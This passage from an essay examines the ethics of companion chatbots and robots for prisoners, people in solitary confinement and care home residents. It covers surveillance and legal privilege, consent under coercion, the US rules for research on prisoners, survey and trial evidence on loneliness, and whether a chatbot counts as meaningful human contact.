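Monitoring could also hurt prisoners' chances of parole. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 people who had been through the parole process. Some felt that parole boards had seen them as manipulative because they did not speak or behave as the board expected a reformed person to. Such a board might treat a practice interview with a chatbot as evidence of coaching, or an angry late-night conversation as a sign of a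 lack of remorse. Savage and colleagues recommend designing parole tools for families, partly because prisons might use tools designed for prisoners against the prisoners who use them.

The danger is greatest for people with a pending case, including the many in local jails who have not been convicted. A man who asks a chatbot whether his account of an evening sounds convincing may be giving prosecutors an earlier version of it. These risks are inferences from how prisons use calls and messages. No case seems to have become public in which a prisoner lost parole or a trial because of what they told a companion chatbot. But outside prison, a growing number of Americans have had their chatbot conversations revealed in court, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

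### Whether any privilege applies

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential conversations with a lawyer from prosecutors, but it probably does not cover conversations with a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could inspect the defendant Bradley Heppner's written exchanges with the chatbot Claude. Heppner had used Claude to prepare for conversations with his lawyers, who had not asked him to. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains that these were not conversations between a lawyer and a client, because Claude has no law licence. Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* adds that privilege requires confidentiality. A prisoner would find confidentiality even harder to show after hearing an announcement that the call was being recorded.

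Rakoff also refused to protect the exchanges as work product, meaning material prepared for a legal case. But this is one trial court's decision, and other courts may rule differently. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* reports that a ruling in another case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, did protect AI-assisted work product, and adds that privilege may still cover AI use that a lawyer directs. Such protection could help prisoners who prepare court papers with AI, but it would be little use to someone who mentions the facts of a case while chatting for company.

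Federal courts protect confidential sessions with licensed psychotherapists. A companion chatbot is not licensed, so the protection probably would not apply, even if the conversation closely resembled therapy.

Even privileged calls are not always safe from recording on these networks. Securus allows users to mark a lawyer's number as private to prevent recording, but lawsuits in several states alleged that the company recorded such calls anyway. Securus settled some of the lawsuits and denied intentionally recording protected calls. Unless a prison adopts rules that separate support from surveillance, a prisoner with a pending case would be wise to discuss its facts only with a lawyer on a private line, not with a chatbot.

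## Consent when the alternatives are few

A prisoner who hears that a phone line is recorded and stays on to talk to a chatbot has, in a sense, agreed to the monitoring, but such agreement can mean little. "You give consent by being there," a former prisoner told Eiger and colleagues. Anyone who wanted a phone call, an email or music had to accept the prison's terms.

In a constrained choice, the person controls few of the options and refusing leaves them badly off. Residents of care homes, hospital patients and housebound people often face milder versions than prisoners do. But a bad alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient with appendicitis may die without surgery, and his consent to the operation is still valid.

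### The conditions of valid consent

In medicine and research, valid consent usually has four conditions. The person has to know what they are agreeing to and have the mental capacity to understand and weigh it. They must also agree voluntarily and be free to withdraw without loss. Someone who returns a companion robot will lose its company, but should not lose anything else, such as visits from staff.

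| Person | Information | Capacity | Voluntariness | Withdrawal without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | Knows of the recording, but perhaps not its later uses | Usually has it | The prison controls the alternatives | Can stop, but the records remain |
| Care home resident with dementia | May forget an explanation within hours | Partial, and varies from day to day | Relatives and staff make most decisions | Depends on someone noticing a refusal |
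| Long-stay patient | May not know whether software or an operator is talking | Usually has it, unless very young or ill | Depends on the staff who offer the machine | May fear that refusing will affect their care |
| Housebound widow | The details are in a privacy policy | Usually has it | Nobody confines her, but she has little other company | Can unplug it, but may lose a safety check |

The widow's consent is the most like an ordinary customer's. Her main difficulty is that others can also use the companion to check on her, so she may have to keep it for safety even if she tires of its conversation.

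A prisoner's capacity to consent is sometimes in doubt. Serious mental illness is four to seven times as common in American jails as in the general population, according to an estimate in Adler (2026), *Sympathy for the Robots*. A diagnosis is a reason to check that someone has understood, though it does not remove their capacity. Prison life also affects whether consent is voluntary. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes the argument that confinement under guards' control can make prisoners feel unable to refuse anything staff ask or offer. A prisoner may therefore accept a tablet from an officer even if nobody would have minded a refusal.

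### Threats, offers and baselines

Coercion invalidates consent. *The Belmont Report* (1979), the founding document of American research ethics, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person makes to obtain another's compliance. Offering a lonely man a chatbot does not look like a threat, since he can refuse and be no worse off.

In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a threat would make someone worse off than some baseline, while an offer would not. He took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* illustrates the difference with Nozick's example of a slave whose owner beats him every day. One day the owner promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with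 what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one that the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

In a 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer set out a two-part test for coercion based on a moral baseline. A proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave them worse off than they ought to be, usually because the other party would violate their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. A patient with appendicitis has no reasonable alternative to surgery, but the surgeon is not threatening to violate the patient's rights, so the patient's consent is valid.

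### A chatbot offered in solitary confinement

Suppose a man has spent 23 hours a day alone in a cell for the past 40 days. Officers exchange a few words with him through the door. The prison now offers him two hours a day with a chatbot on a monitored tablet.

This is an offer when judged against his present situation. If he accepts, he gets two hours of conversation, and if he refuses, day 41 will be the same as day 40.

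The moral baseline is much higher. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row, so by that standard the man should have left isolation 25 days ago. The prison keeps him isolated, and so far below the baseline, whether or not he accepts the chatbot. In Nozick's example, the owner uses something he owes the slave, a day without a beating, to make him comply. The prison owes the man human contact but does not make it conditional on his accepting the chatbot. By Wertheimer's test, his consent to the chatbot can therefore be valid even though the prison is wronging him by keeping him in isolation.

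A small change in the terms would reverse this result. Suppose the prison offers him an hour a day with other people, which it already owes him, but only if he lets investigators study his chatbot conversations. This is still an offer compared with his present state, but it is a threat compared with what the prison owes him, because if he refuses, he goes without contact he should have had anyway. Someone who has been alone for 40 days has no reasonable choice but to agree, so his consent would be invalid.

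The answer depends on what the prison owes him, and people disagree about that. The Mandela Rules are not a binding treaty. An official who thinks 40 days of isolation is a fair punishment would set a lower baseline and see only a generous offer in both versions. Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts show where the disagreement lies but cannot settle it.

Adler finds it easy to imagine courts requiring AI-based treatment. If a judge offered someone release on condition that they used a therapy chatbot, refusing would mean jail. By Wertheimer's test, the offer would be coercive if the jail term was unjust, but probably not if the person deserved jail and the judge was offering leniency.

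### Responsibility for the isolation

The prison in this example isolated the man by locking him in the cell and then offered him something to talk to, whereas a charity might make the same offer to someone who was already lonely. David Zimmerman argued that this kind of responsibility can make an offer coercive. He imagined an employer offering a bare living to a destitute person on an island. If the employer is also preventing anyone from building boats, the offer should be compared with the life the worker could have had by leaving. For the prisoner, the comparison would be with a day among other people, which he would presumably prefer to the chatbot.

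The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over such offers may be mostly verbal, because the ban on boats, rather than the offer, coerces the islander. This seems right for the chatbot too, since taking the tablet away would not make the man any freer. Zimmerman's example still helps in judging suppliers, since a company that had no part in isolating prisoners is in a different position from one whose contract requires the prison to cut visits.

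Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, describe "coercion as subjection", a weaker kind of coercion that harms people without invalidating their consent. It occurs when someone has to serve another party's purposes, which they do not share, because that party offers their only escape from something unbearable. If a prison supplies a chatbot only to relieve a prisoner's loneliness, he and the prison want the same thing, and there is no subjection. If the prison mainly wants to gather intelligence from him, or to run the wing with fewer officers, he has to serve those aims to get any conversation.

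This harm comes in degrees, and enough benefit can outweigh it. The idea fits prison chatbots well because it explains why an offer can be troubling even when a prisoner would be sensible to accept it. It also makes the prison's motives relevant, although they may be mixed and hard to establish.

### Undue inducement and exploitation

An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts someone's judgment of the risks. Wertheimer and Miller (2008) argue in *Payment for research participation* that an offer of benefit can never be coercion but can sometimes be an undue inducement. A man in solitary confinement might be so eager to hear a voice that he ignores the warning that prosecutors could obtain the recordings. But if he understands that risk and decides that two hours of conversation are worth it, his judgment may be sound.

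Millum and Garnett found no evidence that paying research volunteers makes their decisions worse. However, in two of the three studies they cite, participants answered questions about hypothetical research. The results may not apply to someone who has hardly spoken to anyone for weeks.

Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer* defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, with or without their consent. Suppose a company charges a prisoner several hours' wages for a short chatbot call and uses the recording to train a product it sells elsewhere. He may still prefer the call to silence, and may even feel the kind of gratitude that one former prisoner called "technology Stockholm syndrome", but neither makes the price fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation adds that institutions can exploit people through unfair rules. A prison that allows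 only one supplier could do this even if everyone at the company was polite and honest.

These problems need different remedies. To end coercion, the prison has to stop making what it already owes the man conditional on his consent. To avoid an undue inducement, it can lower the risks, for example by keeping the conversations from prosecutors, or give him a few days to think. To end exploitation, it needs to offer him fairer terms.

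Millum and Garnett argue that making an offer less attractive, as people who worry about pressure often suggest, does nothing to reduce coercion, which depends on how bad the alternative is. Cutting an imprisoned man's chatbot time from two hours to 20 minutes would leave him just as dependent on the prison and give him less in return. Where an offer involves subjection, they suggest compensating for the harm with a larger benefit.

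### Refusing on the prisoner's behalf

Suppose a prisoner wants to use a chatbot, but an ethics committee decides that he cannot choose freely and bans it. The ban is meant to protect his freedom, but it removes one of his few options without giving him visitors or time out of his cell.

*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci 2019) defends a view about employment that would support this objection. On this view, a job can be wrongfully exploitative even if the worker consents and benefits, but that consent and benefit can still be good reasons for outsiders not to prevent it. Strict safeguards can cause a similar problem. Adler calls human oversight of AI necessary in high-stakes settings, but warns that requiring it everywhere could make the technology too expensive where human help is hardest to get.

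This objection is convincing when it comes from a charity that can only provide the chatbot or withhold it. It is much weaker when it comes from the prison, which imposes the silence and could instead move the man out of isolation or let him phone his sister. The objection also assumes the chatbot would make him better off. No published trial has shown this for a companion chatbot in prison, and he could end up worse off than in silence if a conversation counted against him at a parole hearing.

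### American rules for research on prisoners

The United States has special rules for research on prisoners because of past abuses. After the Nazi experiments in concentration camps, the Nuremberg Code required research subjects to have free power of choice, and many people thought this ruled out prisoners. Drug testing in American prisons continued anyway. By 1975, at least 3,600 American prisoners had been the first humans given new drugs in safety tests, according to an industry survey cited in *Prisoners as Research Subjects*.

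After journalists exposed abuses in prison research, Congress asked a national commission to examine it. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) describes how the commission considered in 1976 whether respecting prisoners meant letting them volunteer or protecting them from exploitation, if necessary by keeping them out of research. The commission chose protection, although the participants it had met at a Michigan prison generally valued taking part and felt free to withdraw.

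The resulting rules date from 1978 and form Subpart C of federal regulation 45 CFR 46, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) last amended in 2024. They require the ethics board reviewing a study to include a prisoner or a qualified prisoner representative. The board can approve the study only if volunteers outside prison would accept similar risks and prison staff cannot arbitrarily influence who takes part. The board also needs adequate assurance that parole boards will ignore participation, and researchers must tell prisoners this beforehand.

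Subpart C also limits how much prisoners can gain from taking part in a study. The board must compare the study's advantages with the prison's general living conditions, medical care, food, amenities and opportunities to earn money. It cannot approve the study if the advantages are so large that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks "in the limited choice environment of the prison".

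The worse a prison treats people, the more likely a study of companion chatbots is to exceed this limit. Two hours with a chatbot would be a minor perk in a prison with daily visits and plenty of activities, but it might be the best part of the day for a man in solitary. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the chatbot to everyone on a wing and asking for consent only to questionnaires and access to conversations. If they introduced it on different wings in random order, they would still have a comparison group.

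HHS permits only certain categories of research on prisoners. A chatbot trial would probably qualify as a study of a practice likely to improve their health or wellbeing. If people in the control group might not benefit, HHS has to consult experts and publish a notice before the study can go ahead.

### The case that the rules exclude prisoners

Critics say that these rules have kept prisoners out of research that could help them. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that in the late 1990s only about 15% of American institutions doing clinical research included prisoners. In 1997, New York State's prisons held an estimated 9,456 people with HIV, of whom only eight were in clinical trials. The rules may not be the only cause, since prisons can refuse researchers access and often transfer prisoners partway through a study.

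Other people can discourage participation too. IRB Advisor's *Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns* describes interviews with prisoners who had joined clinical trials. Seventeen of them (31%) said that a relative, friend or fellow prisoner had discouraged them, and some correctional officers openly disliked the research. The sample did not include prisoners who had stayed out of the trials because of this pressure. Ethics boards mostly look for pressure to take part, but an officer who mocks men for talking to a tablet could also stop someone from choosing freely.

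The Institute of Medicine's committee recommended involving prisoners in the design of studies and weighing each study's risks and benefits instead of using fixed categories, but the categories are still in force. Researchers also choose to exclude current prisoners, as Eiger and colleagues did to protect them. That was reasonable for their study, but if everyone studying prison chatbots did the same, nobody would measure loneliness among the prisoners who use them.

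### Companions supplied as ordinary products

Subpart C covers only research that HHS conducts or supports, so it does not apply to a jail that simply installs ViaChat or to a company that lets prisoners phone Nova. A university team using HHS money to give 30 prisoners a chatbot would need a prisoner or prisoner representative on its ethics board and an assurance about parole, while a company could supply the same chatbot to 30,000 prisoners without either. State law or the prison's own policies might impose other conditions, but Eiger and colleagues note that many consumer protections exclude prisoners.

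One reason to regulate research more strictly than products is that researchers ask people to take risks partly for the benefit of others, whereas a product should benefit the person using it. This distinction is less convincing when nobody has tested the product in prison and the company uses prisoners' conversations to improve it.

Bioethics Today argues that independent review should largely remove the worry about undue inducement in research, because a board has already judged the study reasonable without counting the payment. Nobody has to make that judgment before a prison introduces a chatbot. The prisoner must assess the risks alone, perhaps from terms of service on a shared kiosk. The same gap exists outside prison. In New York's ElliQ programme, for instance, accepting the company's terms took the place of a research consent process.

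### Proxy consent, assent and dissent in dementia

People with dementia have fewer specific research protections than prisoners. The National Academies list extra federal research rules for prisoners, children, and pregnant women and newborns, but none for adults who lack capacity. Researchers usually rely on proxy consent, in which a relative or guardian decides for the person.

*The Belmont Report* advises choosing a proxy who is likely to understand the person's situation and act in their best interest. The proxy should also be able to watch the research as it proceeds and withdraw the person if necessary. This standard is hard to meet when a resident uses a companion robot every day. A daughter who visits on Sundays may see her mother enjoying the robot and never learn that it frightens her at night, unless staff tell her. The home's managers would be poor proxies in the daughter's place,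 because they may want to use the robot to save staff time.

Proxies can also refuse something the resident would enjoy, as the families who refused consent in the Pepper trial may have done. A proxy should consider what the person used to value as well as what seems good for them now. People in the early stages of dementia could help by saying in advance whether they would accept a talking machine, and whether they would let it imitate someone they know.

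A resident who cannot give valid consent may still be able to assent, meaning to show willingness, for example by reaching for the robot, talking to it or brightening when it arrives. Sitting quietly in front of it is not enough, because someone with advanced dementia may sit quietly in front of anything. The proxy's consent is still needed even when the resident assents, because she may enjoy the robot's company without knowing that it records her.

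Dissent is a refusal, in words or behaviour. A resident may push a robot away, turn her head, try to leave or become agitated whenever it speaks. In the Paro trial by Inoue and colleagues, staff could exclude a resident for signs of aversion alone.

*The Belmont Report* says that researchers should respect the objections of people who cannot give informed consent, unless the study provides a treatment that is unavailable elsewhere. A companion robot would rarely meet that exception, because a care home can usually offer music, a soft toy or time with a member of staff instead. Staff should therefore not keep putting the robot in front of someone who pushes it away, even if a relative has consented.

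A resident's behaviour can be hard to interpret. When Mme R. hands back the phone after ten minutes with her AI grandson, she may only be tired. Another resident might push a robot away because she is in pain or its voice is too loud for her hearing aid. Ms Liu in Suzhou, who could speak for herself, disliked her robot at first but came to miss it. Staff could reasonably end a session at the first sign of dissent, look for a simple cause and try again another day. If the resident keeps refusing, staff should take the robot away.

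## Whether machines replace human contact

A care home resident can refuse a robot, but she has no say in whether the manager schedules fewer staff because other residents use one. Replacing staff with machines can therefore affect people who never agreed to use a machine.

### Users, relatives and institutions

Users may seek people out less, as Martha Lipham did when she stayed in with her ElliQ instead of playing bingo. She was free to go and preferred not to, so it is hard to say anyone wronged her. A prisoner has less contact to give up, but he could still skip an hour in the yard or stop phoning his sister.

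Relatives may visit or call less. A son who rings every evening to check that his mother has taken her pills may ring twice a week once an app shows him that she has. His mother has not withdrawn from anyone, and she could truthfully tell a researcher that the robot had not changed her habits. The remaining calls can also improve when they no longer have to cover practical tasks, as CJ Jones found with his father in Missouri.

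The institution may cut staff time or visits. In a hypothetical home with 60 residents, suppose staff spend five fewer minutes a day talking to each resident because robots now do some of the talking. The home saves five hours of staff time a day, or 35 hours a week. That is about one full-time job, worth about $28,000 a year at the American median care wage of $15.43 an hour. Each resident, including those who turned the robot down, loses about 30 hours of conversation with staff a year. The manager can make this cut without dismissing anyone by leaving a vacancy unfilled.

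To find out whether machines replace human contact, researchers would have to ask users about their outings, count relatives' names in the visitors' book and check the staff rota. Nearly all have relied only on what users told them. In the Tokyo trial, contact with family and friends hardly changed, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable fall. No published trial seems to have measured whether staff talk to residents less in homes that have companion robots.

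The closest evidence on staffing is mildly reassuring. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers, mainly on flexible contracts. But most of those robots monitored or lifted residents. Someone still has to operate a lifting robot, while a companion robot is useful to a manager partly because nobody has to be in the room.

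### The Guangzhou survey

The most detailed recent data on older people's chatbot use and human contacts come from Chen and colleagues' survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, between March and May 2026. They recruited participants through six community health centres and the surrounding neighbourhoods. They counted someone as a companionship user if that person had talked to an AI in the past three months for company, to share experiences or feelings, or for reassurance. Of the participants, 168 met this definition, and most of them used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot. The other 259 either used no AI or used it only for practical tasks.

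Each person answered three loneliness questions, giving a score from 3 to 9, and the six questions of the Lubben scale, which runs from 0 to 30 and counts only human family and friends. Users had smaller circles than non-users (14.4 against 16.6) but were less lonely (5.0 against 5.9). Chen and colleagues then adjusted for differences in age, education, income, health, bereavement and confidence with smartphones, among other things. Their model gives the remaining gap between users and non-users as:

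gap in loneliness = −1.175 + 0.587 × (Lubben score − 15.7) ÷ 5

At the average Lubben score of 15.7, users scored about 1.2 points lower on the loneliness scale than similar non-users. The gap was 1.6 points at a Lubben score of 12 and 0.7 points at a score of 20. The difference in loneliness between users and non-users of AI companions was therefore largest among those who had the fewest people to turn to.

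This would fit the idea that chatbots comfort isolated people, but Chen and colleagues asked all the questions on a single occasion, so they cannot tell whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first. For example, two women might both have scored 12 in April. One had scored 12 for years before she downloaded Doubao. The other had scored 18, then gradually stopped ringing two old friends because the chatbot was easier to talk to. Their questionnaires would look the same, even though the first woman had gained some company and the second had lost some. The loneliness result is also hard to interpret, because people who already feel fairly content may be more willing to try chatting with a machine. Adjusting for education and phone skills removes only the differences that the researchers measured. They acknowledge that chatbots may displace human contact and that their survey could not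 test this.

Among the 168 users, those who depended more on the chatbot tended to be lonelier. Each extra point on a five-point dependence scale, which covered signs such as finding it hard to stop talking to the AI, was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness. Loneliness may have caused the dependence, or the reverse.

The survey also left out most people in enforced isolation. Care home residents were not eligible, and only 17% of respondents had any limitation in their daily activities. Findings for other users are less favourable. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. That finding is a correlation too, and people may confide in a chatbot because they already feel bad.

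### Following users for a year

Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection on the same broad measure, but it did predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. The researchers call their analyses exploratory. If people in Guangzhou behave similarly, many users there probably had small social circles before they started using a chatbot.

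In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were then using chatbots more intensively, more for company or to disclose more personal things spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that users withdraw from others, but the follow-up survey measured chatbot use and time with people at once, so, as in Guangzhou, it is unclear which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not return, and their experiences may have been different.

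### What randomised experiments add

Researchers can separate cause from effect by deciding at random who uses a chatbot. Several have run randomised trials lasting three or four weeks with members of the general public, but not all of these trials randomised whether participants used a chatbot.

In the largest of these studies, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal workings of a language model so that some people got a warm version designed to build a relationship with them and others got a cool, formal one. Within the month, the two groups barely differed on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness (0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10).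 Both groups talked to an AI, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with people who didn't. The warm versions did make people sadder when conversations ended and more eager for AI companionship in future, even as the early appeal of those versions faded.

The amount of use is harder to study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied the topics and whether the chatbot spoke or wrote. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, but participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation. Socialising also fell slightly across the whole sample. Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain the fall, and there was no group without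 the chatbot for comparison.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that did include a group without a chatbot. Researchers assigned people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for three weeks. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

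Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Those who gave it up for a fortnight saw more people in person during that time than those who gave it up for a day, by about 0.18 standard deviations. In 8% of their comments on what had changed, the fortnight group mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues with things they would otherwise have taken to an AI. In 42%, they reported little or no change in their social lives. Zhao and colleagues suggest that even practical use of AI may displace small conversations. A prisoner who asks a chatbot about a bus route instead of asking his cellmate misses one of these conversations.

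None of this applies easily to someone in a cell or a locked ward. Members of the public can put down the chatbot and go out, so a machine could displace a good deal of their human contact. A man in solitary confinement has almost none to lose, and he may gain more from talking to a machine. In the Canadian experiment, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness and chatting with an AI did not. Its senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, says in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as older adults. However, a prisoner with unlimited use of a tablet might talk to a chatbot for much longer than the five or ten minutes a day tested.

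A larger gap in this evidence is that the experiment could not test whether jails and care homes would change their visiting hours in response to conversational AI. The best guide to that is how institutions have treated earlier communication technology.

### Video calls and the end of jail visits

American jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, began offering video visits in the 1990s and adopted them widely in the 2010s. In Travis County, Texas, the sheriff's office switched half of all visits to video in 2009 and ended in-person visits in 2013, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Travis County, Texas*. Jail officials have argued that video is more efficient and allows more frequent visits. Rabuy (2015), *In-person family visits will return to Austin, Texas*, reports that the number of visits in Travis County fell by 28% and that the county voted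 in September 2015 to bring back in-person visits.

Washington State's prisons added video calls without taking visits away, and the two seemed to support each other. The Vera Institute's *The Impact of Video Visits on Washington State Prisons* reports that prisoners who used video regularly received 40% more in-person visits than before, and those with nine or more video visits a year received 49% more. Prisoners who used the service described it as a way to strengthen their relationships with loved ones, and the Vera Institute suggests that these stronger bonds made visitors more willing to travel long distances. The study did not assign video visits at random, so families who were already growing closer may have increased both kinds of visit. *A New Role for Technology* (Digard, 2018) reports that only 11.5% of the prisoners studied used the service, partly because half an hour cost $12.95.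 Still, the comparison with Texas suggests that the decision whether to keep in-person visits mattered more than the technology.

Prison Policy Initiative found that almost three-quarters of jails that adopted video visits also banned in-person visits. There are no national figures on current practice, but Gigafact reported in July 2026 that only 25 of Oklahoma's 77 county jails allowed in-person visits. Some counties have built new jails without space for visitors, according to Connecticut Public's *Jails are embracing video-only visits, but some experts say screens aren't enough* (2023). This makes the change very hard to reverse.

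Jails cite security and staffing as reasons for replacing in-person visits with video. Both concerns are real, since visitors can bring in contraband and officers have to search and supervise them. In St. Clair County, Michigan, the earlier visits took place through a glass partition, and a lawyer for the county told the Detroit Free Press that video was easier and more reliable. But jails also earn money from calls. Families in St. Clair County pay $12.99 for 20 minutes of video, and the county gets a share, according to a complaint quoted by Bridge Michigan. In Adams County, Colorado, families allege in Singleton Schreiber's *Class Action Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) that the county receives at least 40% of what they pay for video calls and 80% of what they pay for phone calls.

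Children and parents have brought four lawsuits against such bans since March 2024, with help from the non-profit Civil Rights Corps. Trial courts dismissed both Michigan cases, and the families appealed. In the St. Clair case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge held that the state constitution protects no right to family association inside a penal institution and that the jail's interests justified its policy. In January 2026, a Colorado judge refused to order visits to resume while the Adams County case continued, and the families have appealed that decision. The newest suit, described in Civil Rights Corps' *Defending Children’s Right to Hug Their Parents in Solano County*, began in California in July 2026.

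The families have had more success outside the courtroom. After they sued Genesee County, Michigan, its sheriff restored in-person visits in 2024, after more than a decade without them. Young children can now visit one Saturday a month, and older children and adults can visit two. The sheriff told Bridge Michigan that the jail had seen no problems with contraband or violence. He also said that ending visits had become standard practice "for staffing and as a revenue source", and that he had never thought about it before. Care home managers could cut conversation with just as little thought.

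### Scanned mail

Prisons have treated letters similarly. By January 2026, at least 78% of American prisoners could no longer receive physical mail directly, according to Sharman's *Most U.S. Prisoners Now Barred from Directly Receiving Physical Mail*. Until 2017, every state prison system delivered it. For these prisoners, staff or a contractor now copy each letter and provide a photocopy or a file on a tablet. The original is often destroyed. In copied photographs, relatives' faces can come out as dark blurs.

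Officials say scanning mail keeps out drugs soaked into paper. Sharman finds little data to support this and cites Florida prison records in which routine mail accounted for just over 1% of the contraband seized each year. Securus, which runs Missouri's tablets, scans mail for states that hold about a fifth of American prisoners. It also sells electronic messaging, which families have more reason to pay for when a scanned photograph looks much worse than one sent for a fee. Nevada is the only state whose legislature has forbidden its prisons to withhold physical mail.

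Unlike a video call or a scanned letter, a chatbot's reply does not come from a person who cares about the prisoner, so a jail would find it hard to present a chatbot as a substitute for a child's visit. It could much more easily present one as a substitute for a caseworker's interview, a chaplain's round or an officer's ten minutes at the cell door, which are often the only conversations an isolated prisoner has.

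### Would a chatbot count as "meaningful human contact"?

The Mandela Rules prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row and permit shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and with independent review. They define solitary confinement as isolation for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful contact, so a prison can avoid meeting this definition by letting a prisoner out of isolation for more than two hours a day or by giving him meaningful contact while he is confined.

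The contact test is therefore important, but the rules do not define it. The fullest interpretation is *Essex Paper 3* (2017), guidance that Penal Reform International and the University of Essex produced after a meeting of experts. It requires face-to-face contact that has no physical barriers, is more than fleeting and allows for empathy. An officer pushing a tray through the hatch does not provide this, nor do prisoners shouting to one another through a vent. Staff, other prisoners, relatives and outside visitors can all provide it if the conversation goes beyond prison routine. Canadian law similarly requires prisons to make every reasonable effort to ensure that human contact for prisoners in segregation units does not take place through bars, security glass, door hatches or screens.

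By this standard, even a phone call from a prisoner's sister falls short because it is not face to face. A chatbot falls further short because no human is at the other end. The BOCCO emo operators in Tokyo are harder to judge. They were people and could be kind, but participants never saw them and did not know who was replying at any given hour.

No published study has tested whether talking to a machine reduces the harm of solitary confinement, and the results from older people at home are too modest to assume that it would. The rule is meant to prevent the psychological damage that isolation causes, so if two hours a day with a chatbot prevented it, someone could reasonably object that requiring a human takes the rule too literally.

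Human contact also does things that good conversation alone would not. A chaplain who sits with a prisoner can see that he has lost weight or has bruises, and can tell someone outside the prison. The prisoner can also do something for the chaplain, such as making him laugh. In the Canadian student experiment, the chatbot expressed more empathy than human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the experiment, told UBC News that AI companions may lack the opportunity for users to give support.

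If chatbots counted as human contact, a prison could keep a man in his cell for 24 hours a day, give him a talking tablet and say that he was not in solitary confinement. The 15-day limit would then no longer apply to him. This is a strong reason to keep the word "human" in its ordinary sense, whatever the technology can do.

Prisons need not withhold chatbots from people in isolation just because chatbots do not replace human contact. The Mandela Rules require prisons to alleviate the harmful effects of separating a prisoner from others, and a chatbot could be one way of doing so, along with books, a radio or a window. A prisoner with a chatbot would still be in solitary confinement, and the prison would still have to end it by day 15.

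### The argument about lost contact

Robert and Linda Sparrow opposed robot carers partly because they expected them to reduce human contact. In their 2006 paper, they argued that even a robot that only cleaned floors could leave an older person lonelier, because the cleaner it replaced might have been one of the few people who stopped to chat. They thought it naive to expect care providers under financial pressure to spend the time robots saved on more conversation. The history of jail visits partly supports this prediction, although care homes do not usually earn money from isolating their residents and may compete for families who would object.

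Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), put the reduction of human contact first among six ethical concerns about robots in elder care. They were less absolute than the Sparrows, accepting that a robot could also increase contact, for instance by giving residents and visitors something to talk about or by helping a frail person get about. They thought the same robot could be good or bad for a resident, depending on how the rest of her day changed.

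Nancy Jecker argued in favour of sociable robots in *You've Got a Friend in Me* (2021), written when the COVID-19 pandemic had closed many care homes to visitors. Her premise was that a society owes its members a basic level of certain capabilities, including the ability to form bonds with others. She concluded that societies should make reasonable efforts to offer older people a robot companion where isolation threatens that ability. Her argument implies that withholding a robot can also be neglect, which is the usual worry about providing one.

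Much of the disagreement is about how much human contact users would have without the machine. Defenders of companion robots often argue, as Greg Olsen did in New York, that many users would otherwise have nobody. This argument is most plausible late at night, or for a widow in a rural area whose friends have died.

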